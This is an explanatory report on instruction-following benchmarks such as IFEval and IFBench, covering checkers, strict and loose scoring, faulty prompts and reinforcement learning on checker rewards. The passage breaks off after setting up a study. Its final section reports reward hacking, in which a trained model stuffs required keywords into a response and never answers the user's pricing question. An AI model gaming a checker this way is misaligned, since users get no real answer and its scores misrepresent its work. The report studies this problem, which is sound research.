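# Instruction-following benchmarks under rewording: what the IFEval family measures and how compliance varies with phrasing

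## What instruction-following tests measure and what counts as rewording

An instruction-following benchmark tests whether a language model does what a user's message requires. A language model is a program that takes in text (the prompt) and produces more text (the response), one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for grading the responses, and a model's score is usually the share of prompts on which its response passes. Because every developer uses the same prompts and rule, scores can be compared between different models or between this year's model and last year's.

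The fixed prompts are also a weakness. A score records how a model did on those particular sentences, but the people who quote it usually want to know how the model will do when another user words the same demand differently. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, uses the term "measurement construct" for the ability that a test should capture. Here the construct is the ability to obey explicit, checkable conditions. If the score depends heavily on how the test's builders phrased those conditions, it measures something narrower.

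### Requests and constraints

Most detailed messages to a chatbot combine a request with constraints. The request is the task, such as writing a limerick or explaining the difference between a levee and an embankment. The constraints are conditions on the response, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or an order to answer only in Korean. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, write this as a task *t* plus one or more output constraints *c*, and the model must perform *t* while following *c*.

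In practice, a constraint is whatever the test's builders wrote a check for, and everything else in the prompt counts as part of the request. In one prompt from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink, wants the answer to include a name, a location and a year, and limits it to fewer than 487 words. Most readers would call both the list of items and the word limit conditions on the response, but the test treats only the word limit as a constraint because that is the only part it grades. Similarly, a limerick's five lines and rhyme scheme are surely conditions too, but when the user asks for a limerick without commas, the test checks only for commas.

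A request and its constraints can also conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear more than once. A model that complies can use "the" and "mascarpone" only once each, and the recipe will be worse as a result. It therefore helps to distinguish response quality, meaning how well the response answers the request, from compliance with the constraints, since a response can do well on one and badly on the other.

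### People, LLM judges and programs

Human graders can in principle judge whether a response meets any constraint, including whether a blog post is funny. Zhou and colleagues object that human grading is slow and expensive, and that a different set of annotators may not reach the same verdicts. This is partly because some instructions are open to interpretation. When a user asks for "a funny tone", or for detailed reasoning that does not overexplain, two careful graders can disagree without either being wrong.

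An LLM judge is a language model that reads the prompt and the response and returns a verdict. It is much faster than a person and can at least try to assess tone. Its mistakes affect the score of the model under test, so NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. The judge also works from a prompt, so anyone using one to study rewording has to consider how both the judge's prompt and the test prompts are worded. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, tests whether a judge's labels change when the grading job is presented differently. Its basic prompt has the judge label each constraint *yes*, *partial* or *no*, and other versions change the presentation, for instance by listing the constraints in another order.

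The third option is an ordinary program, which this literature calls a checker or verifier. For "at least 400 words", a checker can count the words in the response and compare the total with 400. Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark entirely from what they call verifiable instructions (also called verifiable constraints), those for which a simple, deterministic program can decide whether the response complies. Because the program is deterministic, the same response gets the same verdict every time, whoever runs it. Programs also cost next to nothing to run, so they can grade far more responses than anyone would pay people to grade. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on 5,410 prompts each, for a total of almost a quarter of a million responses.

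Writing a checker still involves decisions, such as what counts as a word. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts every string of characters between spaces, including headings and formatting marks. Another programmer could reasonably leave the headings out, and some responses would then pass under one rule and fail under the other. Unlike the reasons behind a judge's verdict, though, the rule is open to inspection.

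Grading with programs limits coverage, because no short program can tell whether an explanation is clear or a joke works. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that users' constraints are not always simple to check with software, and that these benchmarks concentrate on the ones that are. NAAIMES warns more generally that evaluators who decide to automate grading drift towards whatever a machine can score, and may end up measuring a convenient stand-in for what they cared about. The programs also don't grade whether a response fulfils the underlying request. Dong and colleagues say this of both IFEval and their own extension of it, and defend the choice by arguing that a response must satisfy the constraints to follow the whole prompt. That defence is reasonable but incomplete, because a response that repeated the word "sleep" four hundred times would satisfy a checker for "at least 400 words",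 whatever the user had wanted to read.

Four benchmarks of this kind come up repeatedly in work on rewording. IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, pairs 541 prompts with checkers for 25 types of constraint. IFBench, by Pyatkin and colleagues, uses 300 prompts to test whether models can follow 58 types of constraint unlike those in IFEval. IFEval++, by Dong and colleagues, adds nine altered versions of each IFEval prompt and counts how often a model passes all ten. WISE, by Zhan and colleagues, varies only the wording of the constraint and keeps the request, the target number and the checker fixed.

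### Four ways to change a prompt

Researchers often describe the effect of rewording as prompt sensitivity. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) repeats the usual definition, that a model is sensitive when reformulations with the same meaning lead to large differences in its behaviour or performance. Studies that rewrite prompts do not always preserve the meaning, so a reported "drop under rewritten prompts" can combine the effects of quite different kinds of changes.

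An example from Dong and colleagues shows the differences. The original prompt is a request for a blog post about the best way to get a good night's sleep, with the constraint "at least 400 words". They publish three altered versions. The table adds a fourth, in the row on grammatical form, modeled on the sentences in WISE.

| Change | The sleep prompt afterwards | Settings of the checker | Rewording? |
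|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the whole prompt | A "blog-style article" on the best strategies for sleeping well; "the post should be at least 400 words long" | At least 400 | Yes |
| Different grammatical form for one constraint | Same request; "do not write fewer than 400 words" | At least 400 | Yes |
| Changed value | Same request; "around 450 words" | Around 450 | No |
| Added constraint | Same request and word limit, plus plain text with one blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 | No |

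Two prompts are rewordings of each other if every response that fully satisfies one also satisfies the other. "At least 400 words" and "do not write fewer than 400 words" meet this test. Changing the requirement to "around 450 words" fails it, because a 900-word post satisfies the original prompt but not the new one. Adding the formatting rule also fails, because a post with two blank lines between its paragraphs was acceptable without the rule. Of these cases, only the paraphrase and the change of grammatical form count as rewording.

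Unchanged checker settings don't prove that a prompt has only been reworded, as IFEval++ shows. Dong and colleagues treat the added constraint as a distractor. The prompt includes it, but the checker still tests only the word count, so the settings stay the same even though the user is asking for more. For constraints with no adjustable number, such as "answer in JSON" (a standard format for structured data), they change the request and leave the constraint alone, so the model has a different task while the checker again stays the same.

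A drop in compliance is harder to explain after a paraphrase of the whole prompt than after a change in the constraint's grammatical form, because the paraphrase alters the request as well as the constraint. In the sleep example, "the best way" becomes "the best strategies", a small shift that could plausibly lead a model to plan a different article. A change of grammatical form leaves the request alone. Zhan and colleagues compare sentences such as "Answer using exactly N words", "Do not use more or fewer than N words" and "Avoid using any number of words other than N", each attached to the same request. A response that complies with one of these complies with them all. The sentences still differ in several respects, including their length, the position of the number and how natural they sound. People may also interpret logically equivalent sentences differently, so Zhan and colleagues had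 five annotators judge whether each form really required exactly N words.

The broader kind of test is still legitimate. Dong and colleagues want to know whether a model is dependable across what they call cousin prompts, which express similar intentions with small differences, and they point out that real users change numbers and add conditions as freely as they vary their phrasing. Someone building a product on a language model has good reason to care about all of these changes. But a drop across cousin prompts doesn't measure the effect of phrasing alone, because the prompts can also differ in their numbers and conditions.

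### Why a score might fall

If a model does well on a set of prompts but worse after someone rewrites them, the cause could be the wording, a harder task, chance or the scoring.

A wording effect occurs when a model complies less often with the same demand because of how it is phrased. The direct way to test for one is to change only the phrasing, keeping the request and the checker the same, and compare compliance rates. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues had a related concern that if each constraint were always phrased the same way, a high score might reflect only a model's ability to handle that phrasing.

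If the rewriting changed a value or added a condition, a harder task could also explain a drop in compliance. A model can satisfy "at least 400 words" by writing at length without keeping count, but "around 450" requires it to stop in the right place. A model that fails the second instruction may have understood it but be bad at controlling length, which is a real weakness but unrelated to phrasing.

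The same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next because models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, but NAAIMES notes that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests from many customers. Estimating how much of a drop in score is due to chance requires running the unchanged prompt several times to see how often the result changes. This matters most for a score that requires a model to pass ten versions of a prompt in a row, since each version could fail by chance.

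Scoring errors are the easiest cause to overlook because automated checking seems impartial. Dong and colleagues found IFEval prompts that contradicted their own checkers. In one, the user wanted the letter "o" at least six times, but the program passed only responses with fewer than six. Rewording a prompt can create new mismatches. If a paraphrase changed "at least 400 words" to "roughly 400 words" but the checker still required at least 400, a 390-word post would do what the user asked and still fail. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which graders did not recognise valid answers, which made models look more sensitive to their prompts than they were. Average scores can hide such errors, and NAAIMES recommends that evaluators read responses themselves, especially the failed ones.

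## How IFEval builds, checks and scores its prompts

Most of IFEval's 541 prompts are a sentence or two long, and each contains one or more constraints drawn from 25 types. Zhou and colleagues picked types they considered easy to verify or common in practice, and sorted them into nine groups.

| Group | Types of constraint | Example from the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords (4) | Include certain words; avoid certain words; use a word, or a letter, a set number of times | A cover letter that uses "the" at most once |
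| Language (1) | Write only in a named language | A ten-day itinerary for Biratnagar in Nepali |
| Length (4) | A number of words, sentences or paragraphs; a number of paragraphs, one of which starts with a given word | An essay on Sunni and Shi'a Muslims of at least 1,200 words |
| Detectable content (2) | Add a postscript; leave placeholders in square brackets | An email with at least six placeholders such as [name] |
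| Detectable format (6) | Bullet points, a marked title, highlighted passages, labelled sections, JSON, or a choice from fixed answers | Whether Pikachu is one of the Avengers, answered with one of three set sentences |
| Combination (2) | Repeat the request before answering; give two different responses | Two cover letters with six asterisks between them |
| Letter case (3) | All capitals; all lower case; a number of words in capitals | A Taylor Swift-style song about regrets, all in capitals |
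| Start and end (2) | Finish with an exact phrase; put the whole response in quotation marks | An article that ends "Is there anything else I can help with?" |
| Punctuation (1) | No commas | A haiku about a lion |

The checks are all or nothing, so a response of 399 words fails "at least 400 words" just as a response of four words does, and one comma in a long song breaks a ban on commas. This makes some types of instruction much easier to satisfy than others. A model can add a postscript in one line, but to keep a word out of an essay it has to avoid it in every sentence. *EUREKA* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft evaluation that included nine language models, found that strong models came close to 100% on the language and detectable content groups but complied less than 80% of the time with constraints on keywords and length.

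### From templates to prompts

Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with the simplest way to build such a test, which is to attach constraints in their standard wording to a base prompt such as "write an essay". The constraints might conflict, for example if one required five paragraphs and another fewer than 20 words. The prompts would also all sound alike, so the researchers worried that a model might have mastered only "a certain phrasing of the instruction".

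They built the prompts in four steps instead:

1. They generated base prompts and appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to the end of each.
2. They used few-shot prompting, which means giving a language model a few worked examples followed by a new case, to find illogical prompts, and removed those.
3. They used few-shot prompting again to rephrase every remaining prompt, so that the wording would vary more.
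4. They read the rephrased prompts one by one and edited them by hand.

The third step did vary the wording. One prompt bans commas with the phrase "without using any commas", another with "refrain from using commas" and a third with "Commas are not allowed in the song". A model that understood only the first phrasing would lose marks on the others, so the overall score depends less on any single phrasing than if every ban used the same words.

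This still doesn't test one requirement under several wordings, because the request changes along with the wording. The first phrase belongs to a riddle about a mother on a beach in Humboldt. The last belongs to a song about a man who hates the house where he rents a room, and the user also wants at least ten words of the song in capitals. If a model avoids commas in the riddle but uses one in the song, the phrasing might be responsible. But a song is usually longer than a riddle, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and this one has a second constraint to satisfy. Because IFEval's prompts differ in more than wording, nobody can tell from a score of 90% how many of the failures came from phrasing. WISE later avoided this problem by keeping the request fixed.

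The variety in wording is also uneven, because some constraints, particularly those with fiddly formats, kept their standard wording. At least three prompts, for a haiku, an ice cream pitch and a funny name for a time zone, contain the same long sentence telling the model to repeat the request before answering. The worry that results depend on a particular phrasing largely remains for constraints like these.

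### Strict and loose checks

The strict check runs the checker on the response exactly as the model wrote it, which can fail a response that a reader would accept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model bolds the sentence about the cake in markdown (a common way of marking up plain text), the raw text contains asterisks, so a program that looks for the exact phrase won't find it.

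The loose check is meant to rescue such responses. It uses three edits:

- remove common markdown marks for bold and italics
- remove the first line, in case it is an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- remove the last line, in case it is a sign-off such as "Hope it helps."

Each edit can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the response, including the original with no edits. The loose check passes a constraint if any of the eight versions passes the strict check. In symbols, let $S(r,c)$ be 1 if response $r$ passes the strict check for constraint $c$ and 0 if it fails, and let $T_1,\dots,T_8$ be the eight combinations of edits. Then the loose verdict is

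$$L(r,c)=\max_{t=1,\dots,8} S(T_t(r),c).$$

Loose scoring counts a constraint as met if any of eight versions of the response meets it. One version is the unedited response, so a loose score can never be lower than the strict score for the same responses. Loose scoring checks each constraint separately, so a response can pass one constraint with its first line removed and another with its first line intact, even if no single version satisfies both.

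This leniency lets some responses pass when they shouldn't. Zhou and colleagues point out that removing the first line can bring a response under a word limit that it had broken. Removing that line can also remove a banned comma. If a user banned commas from the entire response and a model opened a comma-free poem with "Sure, here it is:", which is Zhou and colleagues' example of a harmless introduction, the response would fail the strict check but pass the loose one. For this reason, they treat the loose figure as a complement to the strict one.

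### Four accuracy figures from one set of responses

A benchmark whose prompts contain several constraints also needs a rule for partial success. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met, counted across all the prompts together. If there are $P$ prompts, and prompt $p$ has response $r_p$ and constraints $c_{p,1},\dots,c_{p,n_p}$, the two strict figures are

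$$\text{prompt-level}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\prod_{i=1}^{n_p}S(r_p,c_{p,i}),\qquad \text{instruction-level}=\frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{i}S(r_p,c_{p,i})}{\sum_{p}n_p}.$$

Replacing $S$ with $L$ gives the two loose figures.

One of IFEval's own prompts shows how much the four scores can differ. The user asks a riddle about what people catch but never throw, and what they throw but never catch. The reply must have fewer than 20 words and contain a title in double angle brackets. Suppose a model replies in three lines. The first is "This riddle turns on two different meanings of the word catch", the second is the title "A Cold" in the correct brackets, and the third is "You can catch a cold but you cannot throw one". The lines have 11, 2 and 10 words, or 23 in total.

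| Check | Fewer than 20 words | Title | Prompt-level accuracy | Instruction-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Fail, 23 words | Pass | 0 of 1, or 0% | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Loose | Pass, 12 words without the first line | Pass | 1 of 1, or 100% | 2 of 2, or 100% |

The loose pass on the word limit is a false positive, because the user set the limit for the entire reply and the reply broke it. The reply also leaves half of the riddle unanswered, but that affects none of the four figures. If a second prompt with a single constraint is added and the model meets it, prompt-level strict accuracy rises to 1 of 2 (50%) and instruction-level strict accuracy to 2 of 3 (67%).

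Prompt-level strict accuracy is usually the lowest of the four scores because a response that misses any one constraint fails the whole prompt. A model that met each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 73% of prompts with three constraints. Dong and colleagues use prompt-level strict accuracy throughout, following the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2.

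### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Zhou and colleagues tested two models in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 S. They caution against comparing them directly because they differ greatly in size. The last column of this table, added here for later use, is the plain average of the four figures.

| Model | Prompt-level strict | Instruction-level strict | Prompt-level loose | Instruction-level loose | Average of the four |
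|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 83.57% | 79.30% | 85.37% | 81.28% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07% | 55.76% | 46.95% | 59.11% | 51.22% |

The choice of figure matters a good deal, since the same PaLM 2 S responses score 43% under one rule and 59% under another. For GPT-4, the two prompt-level figures differ by 13 prompts that passed only after the responses were edited. The totals don't show how many of those passes were correct and how many were false positives.

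Scores then rose quickly. In 2024, Balachandran and colleagues found that the strongest models from several developers scored 80% to 82% on the prompt-level strict measure. By late 2025, Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 95.9% (519 of 541 prompts) on the same measure, using their corrected version of the prompts. On those corrected prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo from November 2023 scored 61.6%, and 13 of the 46 models in the study scored above 90%.

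Scores that developers reported in autumn 2026 are slightly higher still. LLM Reference's *IFEval*, a leaderboard page that collects scores for 151 models, lists 96.66% for Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B and 96.5% for Sarvam-105B-1711, from the Indian company Sarvam. These models have about 1.7 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has about 750 billion but is listed lower, at 92.4%. Because a model as small as Liquid AI's can match or beat models many times its size, IFEval scores no longer help much in judging which model is more capable overall.

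Differences of a fraction of a point can't reliably rank these models, though, because the developers don't all report the same metric. Sarvam's figure is prompt-level strict accuracy, averaged over four samples, with the model reasoning before it answers. For LFM3-1.7B, LLM Reference lists the sampling temperature but not which of the four accuracies Liquid AI used. For an earlier model, LFM2.5-1.2B, Liquid AI reported the average of all four. That average exceeds prompt-level strict accuracy by 4.4 points on GPT-4's 2023 responses and by 8.2 points on PaLM 2 S's. The difference should shrink as scores approach 100%, but it could easily exceed the 0.16 points that separate LFM3-1.7B from Sarvam's model. The leaderboard also ranks two entries marked "loose" in the same list as the strict ones. In 2024, Balachandran and colleagues complained that release announcements often average the metrics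 into a single number.

### Faulty prompts

As scores approach the ceiling, errors in the test make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Dong and colleagues reviewed IFEval's prompts by hand, drew on reports from other users, and corrected the faults they found. They describe the number of flawed prompts as small, but their table of corrections lists 49 prompts, or 9% of the benchmark.

| Fault | Example | Prompts listed |
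|---|---|---|
| Prompt and checker disagree | The user wants "at least 5 sections", but the checker accepts only exactly five | 37 |
| Prompt and settings contradict each other | The user wants the letter "o" at least six times, but the setting is "less than 6" | 5 |
| Typo | The user wants exactly six asterisks, but the sample line has seven | 1 |
| Incompatible constraints | The model must repeat a request that contains commas and must also use no commas | 6 |

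The first class is by far the largest, and most of it probably comes from the rephrasing that was meant to improve the test. Of its 37 prompts, 29 concern responses written entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case. The checkers for these constraints also require English, and the standard wording in Zhou and colleagues' list of types includes "in English", but the 29 prompts had lost those words. Another four asked for two jokes or the like without saying that the two should be different, which both the standard wording and the checker require. The prompt about sections follows the same pattern, since the standard wording gives a fixed number of paragraphs and has no "at least". In each case a person or a model made a change that looked harmless but altered which responses would satisfy the prompt, so it was not a rewording by the definition given earlier.

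The remaining three prompts in this class have a different problem. In one, the user wants a joke written only in Swahili that includes the English words "thursday" and "amalgamation". Dong and colleagues relaxed the language requirement to allow a few foreign words.

Dong and colleagues also repaired at least one checker. A user had asked for the "#" character to appear at least four times, but the program that counted characters accepted only the letters a to z, so they extended it to accept any character.

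Most of these faults probably have little effect on scores. A model asked in English for a critique in capitals will nearly always write it in English, even if the user doesn't specify the language, and few models would tell the same joke twice. The five prompts with contradictory settings and the six with incompatible constraints are more serious. In the letter "o" case, the original checker fails any model that does what the user asked and can pass one that ignores the request. Dong and colleagues resolved such cases by changing the prompt to match the settings, so their version asks for the letter fewer than six times. This makes the grading consistent but changes some of the benchmark's original demands.

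No response can pass the strict check on the prompt that bans commas and also asks the model to repeat a request containing them. A response can pass the loose check if it repeats the request on the first line and then answers without commas, because the unedited response satisfies the order to repeat and the version without its first line satisfies the ban. The loose check gives a sensible result here, but the prompt should not have been in the test.

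Each prompt is worth 0.18 percentage points, so those 11 prompts are worth about 2 points. If all of them are like the published examples, a model that followed every prompt in the uncorrected set as well as possible would score only about 98% on the prompt-level strict measure. A higher score would be suspicious, because the model would have to pass some prompts by doing the opposite of what the user asked. It might have learned the expected responses during training.

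Two points is also more than separates many of the leading scores. The gap between Liquid AI's model and Sarvam's is smaller than the effect of one prompt on a score. If two developers tested the same model, one on the original prompts and the other on Dong and colleagues' corrected ones, their results could differ by more than that gap even if neither made a mistake.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. If the 541 prompts are treated as a random sample of those this method could have produced, the margin of error on GPT-5's 95.9% is about plus or minus 1.7 points. Balachandran and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, three times on the same sample of IFEval prompts with the temperature at zero and found 14% disagreement between the runs, although the scores for whole groups of constraints moved by only one to four points. LFM3-1.7B's four-point lead over K-EXAONE 2.0 equals about 23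 prompts, which is probably too many for either chance or the 11 worst prompts to explain alone, but part of the lead could come from the two companies reporting different accuracy measures.

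## New constraint types and the effects of training on the checker

A model with a high IFEval score may be good at obeying checkable requirements in general, or only the 25 types in that test. IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues released in July 2025, helps distinguish these possibilities because it uses 58 types that IFEval doesn't contain. It can show how much a score depends on which requirements the test's builders chose, but not how much phrasing matters, because its constraints are new demands rather than rewordings of old ones. Pyatkin and colleagues also used checkers to train models, and later work on that training exposed a weakness in the scores, since a response can pass every check and still be useless.

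### What IFBench contains

Pyatkin and colleagues collected ideas for constraints from language model users and wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying. They kept the ones that a Python function could easily check and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | Use at least a set number of different coordinating conjunctions |
| Ratio | Write two statements for every question |
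| Words | Begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet, going back to A after Z |
| Sentence | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last |
| Format | End every sentence with an emoji |
| Copy | Reproduce the words between two given positions in the prompt |
| Custom | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order, one to a line |

The requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Pyatkin and colleagues used unreleased messages, so models are unlikely to have been trained on them. They attached one or two constraints to each message, except in the custom group, where the constraint is itself the request. Annotators checked that each combination made sense. The benchmark has 300 prompts and uses strict and loose scoring, much as IFEval does.

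In the one-turn setting, the user gives the request and its constraints together. In the multi-turn setting, the model sees a request and a finished reply, and the user then asks the model to rewrite that reply to satisfy a constraint.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Most models did far worse on IFBench than on IFEval at first. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, where most of the benchmark's creators work, published a leaderboard in 2025 that included these models:

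| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 95.0 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 52.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91.3 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 85.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.3 | 35.0 |

Claude 4 Sonnet's scores on the two tests are 49 points apart, and Qwen3 8B's are 51 apart. A mismatch between accuracy measures can't explain gaps that large. *STAIF* (2026), a paper about a training method, reports prompt-level strict accuracy for both tests, with GPT-4.1 scoring 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench. The strange entry in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 65.4% on IFEval, probably comes from a fault in that run, since *STAIF* reports an average of 92.0% for Gemini 2.5.

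Scores have risen considerably since then. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a 294-question version of IFBench five times per model and pools the results. In late November 2026, its *IFBench Benchmark* page listed xAI's Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%.

The top score had barely changed since May, when Ai2 (2026) reported the same 82.9% for Grok 4.20. Ai2's figures also showed large differences between developers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, but three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, nonetheless tied with the Gemini model on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers focus training on coding and tool use, and that this rarely improves precise instruction following.

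Ai2's article also reported that IFBench had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index "due to saturation", explaining that it no longer separated the leading models well enough. That is odd, because models of similar overall ability had recently differed by roughly 20 points on the test. More likely, the best scores had bunched together around 80%, and the remaining differences depended more on each developer's training than on how capable its models were.

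Small differences in IFBench scores mean little. *ComplexIF* (2026), a newer multi-turn benchmark, estimates that a score near 45% on 300 prompts has a margin of error of about 5.6 points either way. The two benchmarks still ranked seven open-weight models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for prompt-level strict accuracy and 0.93 to 0.96 for the other three measures.

### Using the checker as a reward

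Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the 2025 gap to overfitting, meaning that models had learned to handle IFEval's constraints and could not apply that skill to others. But IFBench's constraints also look harder, and harder constraints would produce the same gap in a model that had never been trained for IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues' training experiments provide some evidence about the cause, because they controlled what the model was trained on.

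They call their method IF-RLVR, short for instruction following by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response earns a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely in future. Here the reward comes from the checkers:

1. The researchers take a request from the data behind Tülu 3, an open model from Ai2, and append one or more constraints. These come from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, a set of 29 further types that they wrote for training.
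2. The model writes 16 responses to the prompt.
3. The checkers test every response against every constraint.
4. An algorithm called GRPO compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely.

For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,m_i\,w_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the reward from the checker for constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that the researchers can set. If $v_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and every multiplier and weight is 1, then a response that meets three constraints out of four earns 3. This gives partial credit, unlike prompt-level accuracy. No part of the sum depends on whether the response answers the request.

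In the paper's headline result, IF-RLVR raised Tülu 3 8B (8 billion parameters) from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. The paper's tables give slightly different numbers. Training started from an earlier checkpoint (a saved stage of the model) that scored 81.1 and 25.5, while the headline's starting scores belong to the finished Tülu 3 model. The checkpoint had already been trained with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. After IF-RLVR, it scored 92.2 on IFEval and 44.6 on IFBench. The headline's 45.9 matches the tables' figure for a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it may be a copying error. Ai2's leaderboard lists 43.3. Depending on which final score is used, the model gained 18 to 20 points on IFBench over the checkpoint's 25.5.

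The tables also break the scores down by group, for some of the groups in each test:

| Test and group | DPO checkpoint | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, detectable format and content | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| IFEval, letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| IFEval, keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| IFEval, length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| IFBench, count | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench, format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench, sentence | 13.3 | 36.7 |
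| IFBench, words | 7.0 | 48.1 |

Some of the IFBench gain comes from overlap between IFTrain and IFBench rather than transfer to new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the two sets as separate, but they overlap more than the paper acknowledges. Both contain an almost identically worded instruction to place a keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Other instructions are similar: IFTrain has one to include a palindrome, and IFBench has one to include at least ten. Both sets also contain a task of copying a span of the prompt, with positions counted in characters in one set and in words in the other. The overlap affects the scores of models trained on IFTrain, but not the original comparison between models that had never seen it.

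Pyatkin and colleagues got still higher IFBench scores by starting from base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to chat, and using a template that prompted them to reason before answering. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 53.7. The researchers credit the reasoning, which is plausible, but these runs also allowed responses of up to 10,240 tokens instead of 2,048 and started from different checkpoints.

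### Harder or merely unfamiliar?

The scores before training suggest that IFBench is harder. The DPO checkpoint met 45.3% of the count constraints but only 7.0% of the word constraints. Both groups were new to it, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the gap. The word group includes constraints such as using only words whose length is a prime number, which most people would also find difficult. Pyatkin and colleagues say they set out to include challenging constraints.

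The multi-turn results are consistent with this. After IF-RLVR on one-turn prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 on IFBench's one-turn setting and 71.7 on its multi-turn setting. Both settings use constraints that are not in IFEval, but in the multi-turn setting the model already has a full answer and can concentrate on revising it. One-turn prompts can also contain two constraints, which may account for part of the difference.

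When the researchers ran five other models on their training prompts, most of the models passed the same easy cases and failed the same hard ones. This is some evidence that certain constraints are inherently difficult, but it is weakened because the prompts mixed IFEval's constraint types with new ones, and all five models may have practised the IFEval types.

There is also good evidence that scores depend on which constraints a model was trained on. Pyatkin and colleagues note that developers commonly generate training data for instruction following, and that Nvidia reported using IFEval's own list of constraints to do so for Nemotron-4 340B. In their experiments, adding more of IFEval's constraint types to the training mix raised the IFEval score but had much less effect on the IFBench score.

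Two training methods can differ much more on IFEval than on IFBench. When both started from the same DPO checkpoint and used the same prompts, further DPO produced scores of 79.7 on IFEval and 29.3 on IFBench, while GRPO produced 89.7 and 30.6. GRPO's advantage was 10 points on constraints the model had practised and 1.3 points, or about four prompts, on IFBench. A developer who looked only at IFEval would have concluded that GRPO had made the model much better at following instructions.

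Another experiment kept the constraint types the same and changed the numbers in them. Many constraints have a slot for a value, such as *N* in "at most *N* sentences". Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu's DPO checkpoint in three ways and tested each version on IFEval:

- **Same range:** training and test values came from the same range.
- **Wider range:** the training range included the test range and extended beyond it.
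- **Different range:** the two ranges did not overlap. For the limit on sentences, training values ran from 20 to 40 and test values from 1 to 20.

The version trained on the different range consistently scored lowest. The version trained on the wider range did about as well as the one trained on the same range, and often better. This suggests that a model partly learns to handle particular numbers, and that training on varied numbers makes the skill more general.

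In the sentence example, however, the training limits are also easier to meet. A 15-sentence answer satisfies "at most 30 sentences", so a model could earn the full reward without shortening its usual answer, and would then fail a test prompt with a limit of five sentences. Some of the lower score could therefore come from too little practice with tight limits rather than from a failure to generalise to new numbers.

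Familiarity and difficulty probably both contribute to the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores, with difficulty contributing more. Training directly on IFEval's constraint types raised Tülu's score by about 11 points, while several 2025 models had gaps of around 50 points between the two benchmarks. This comparison is rough, since Tülu may have had similar training before the experiment. A cleaner test would need new constraints that are no harder than IFEval's, which IFBench wasn't designed to provide. IFBench alone is therefore not enough to support Pyatkin and colleagues' conclusion that "most models overfit".

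### Responses that pass without answering

Checkers don't test whether a response answers the request, so a model trained on their results can earn the full reward without answering it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

Pyatkin and colleagues found an example in a model they had trained. The user asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, four particular keywords, the word "interview" at least five times and at least six highlighted passages. The model wrote "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" over and over, mostly in bold, and never attempted the calculation.

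In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) examined how common this problem is. They measured constraint satisfaction with the prompt-level loose score on IFBench. To measure response quality, they had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each rate from 1 to 10 how well a response answered the request, then averaged the ratings.

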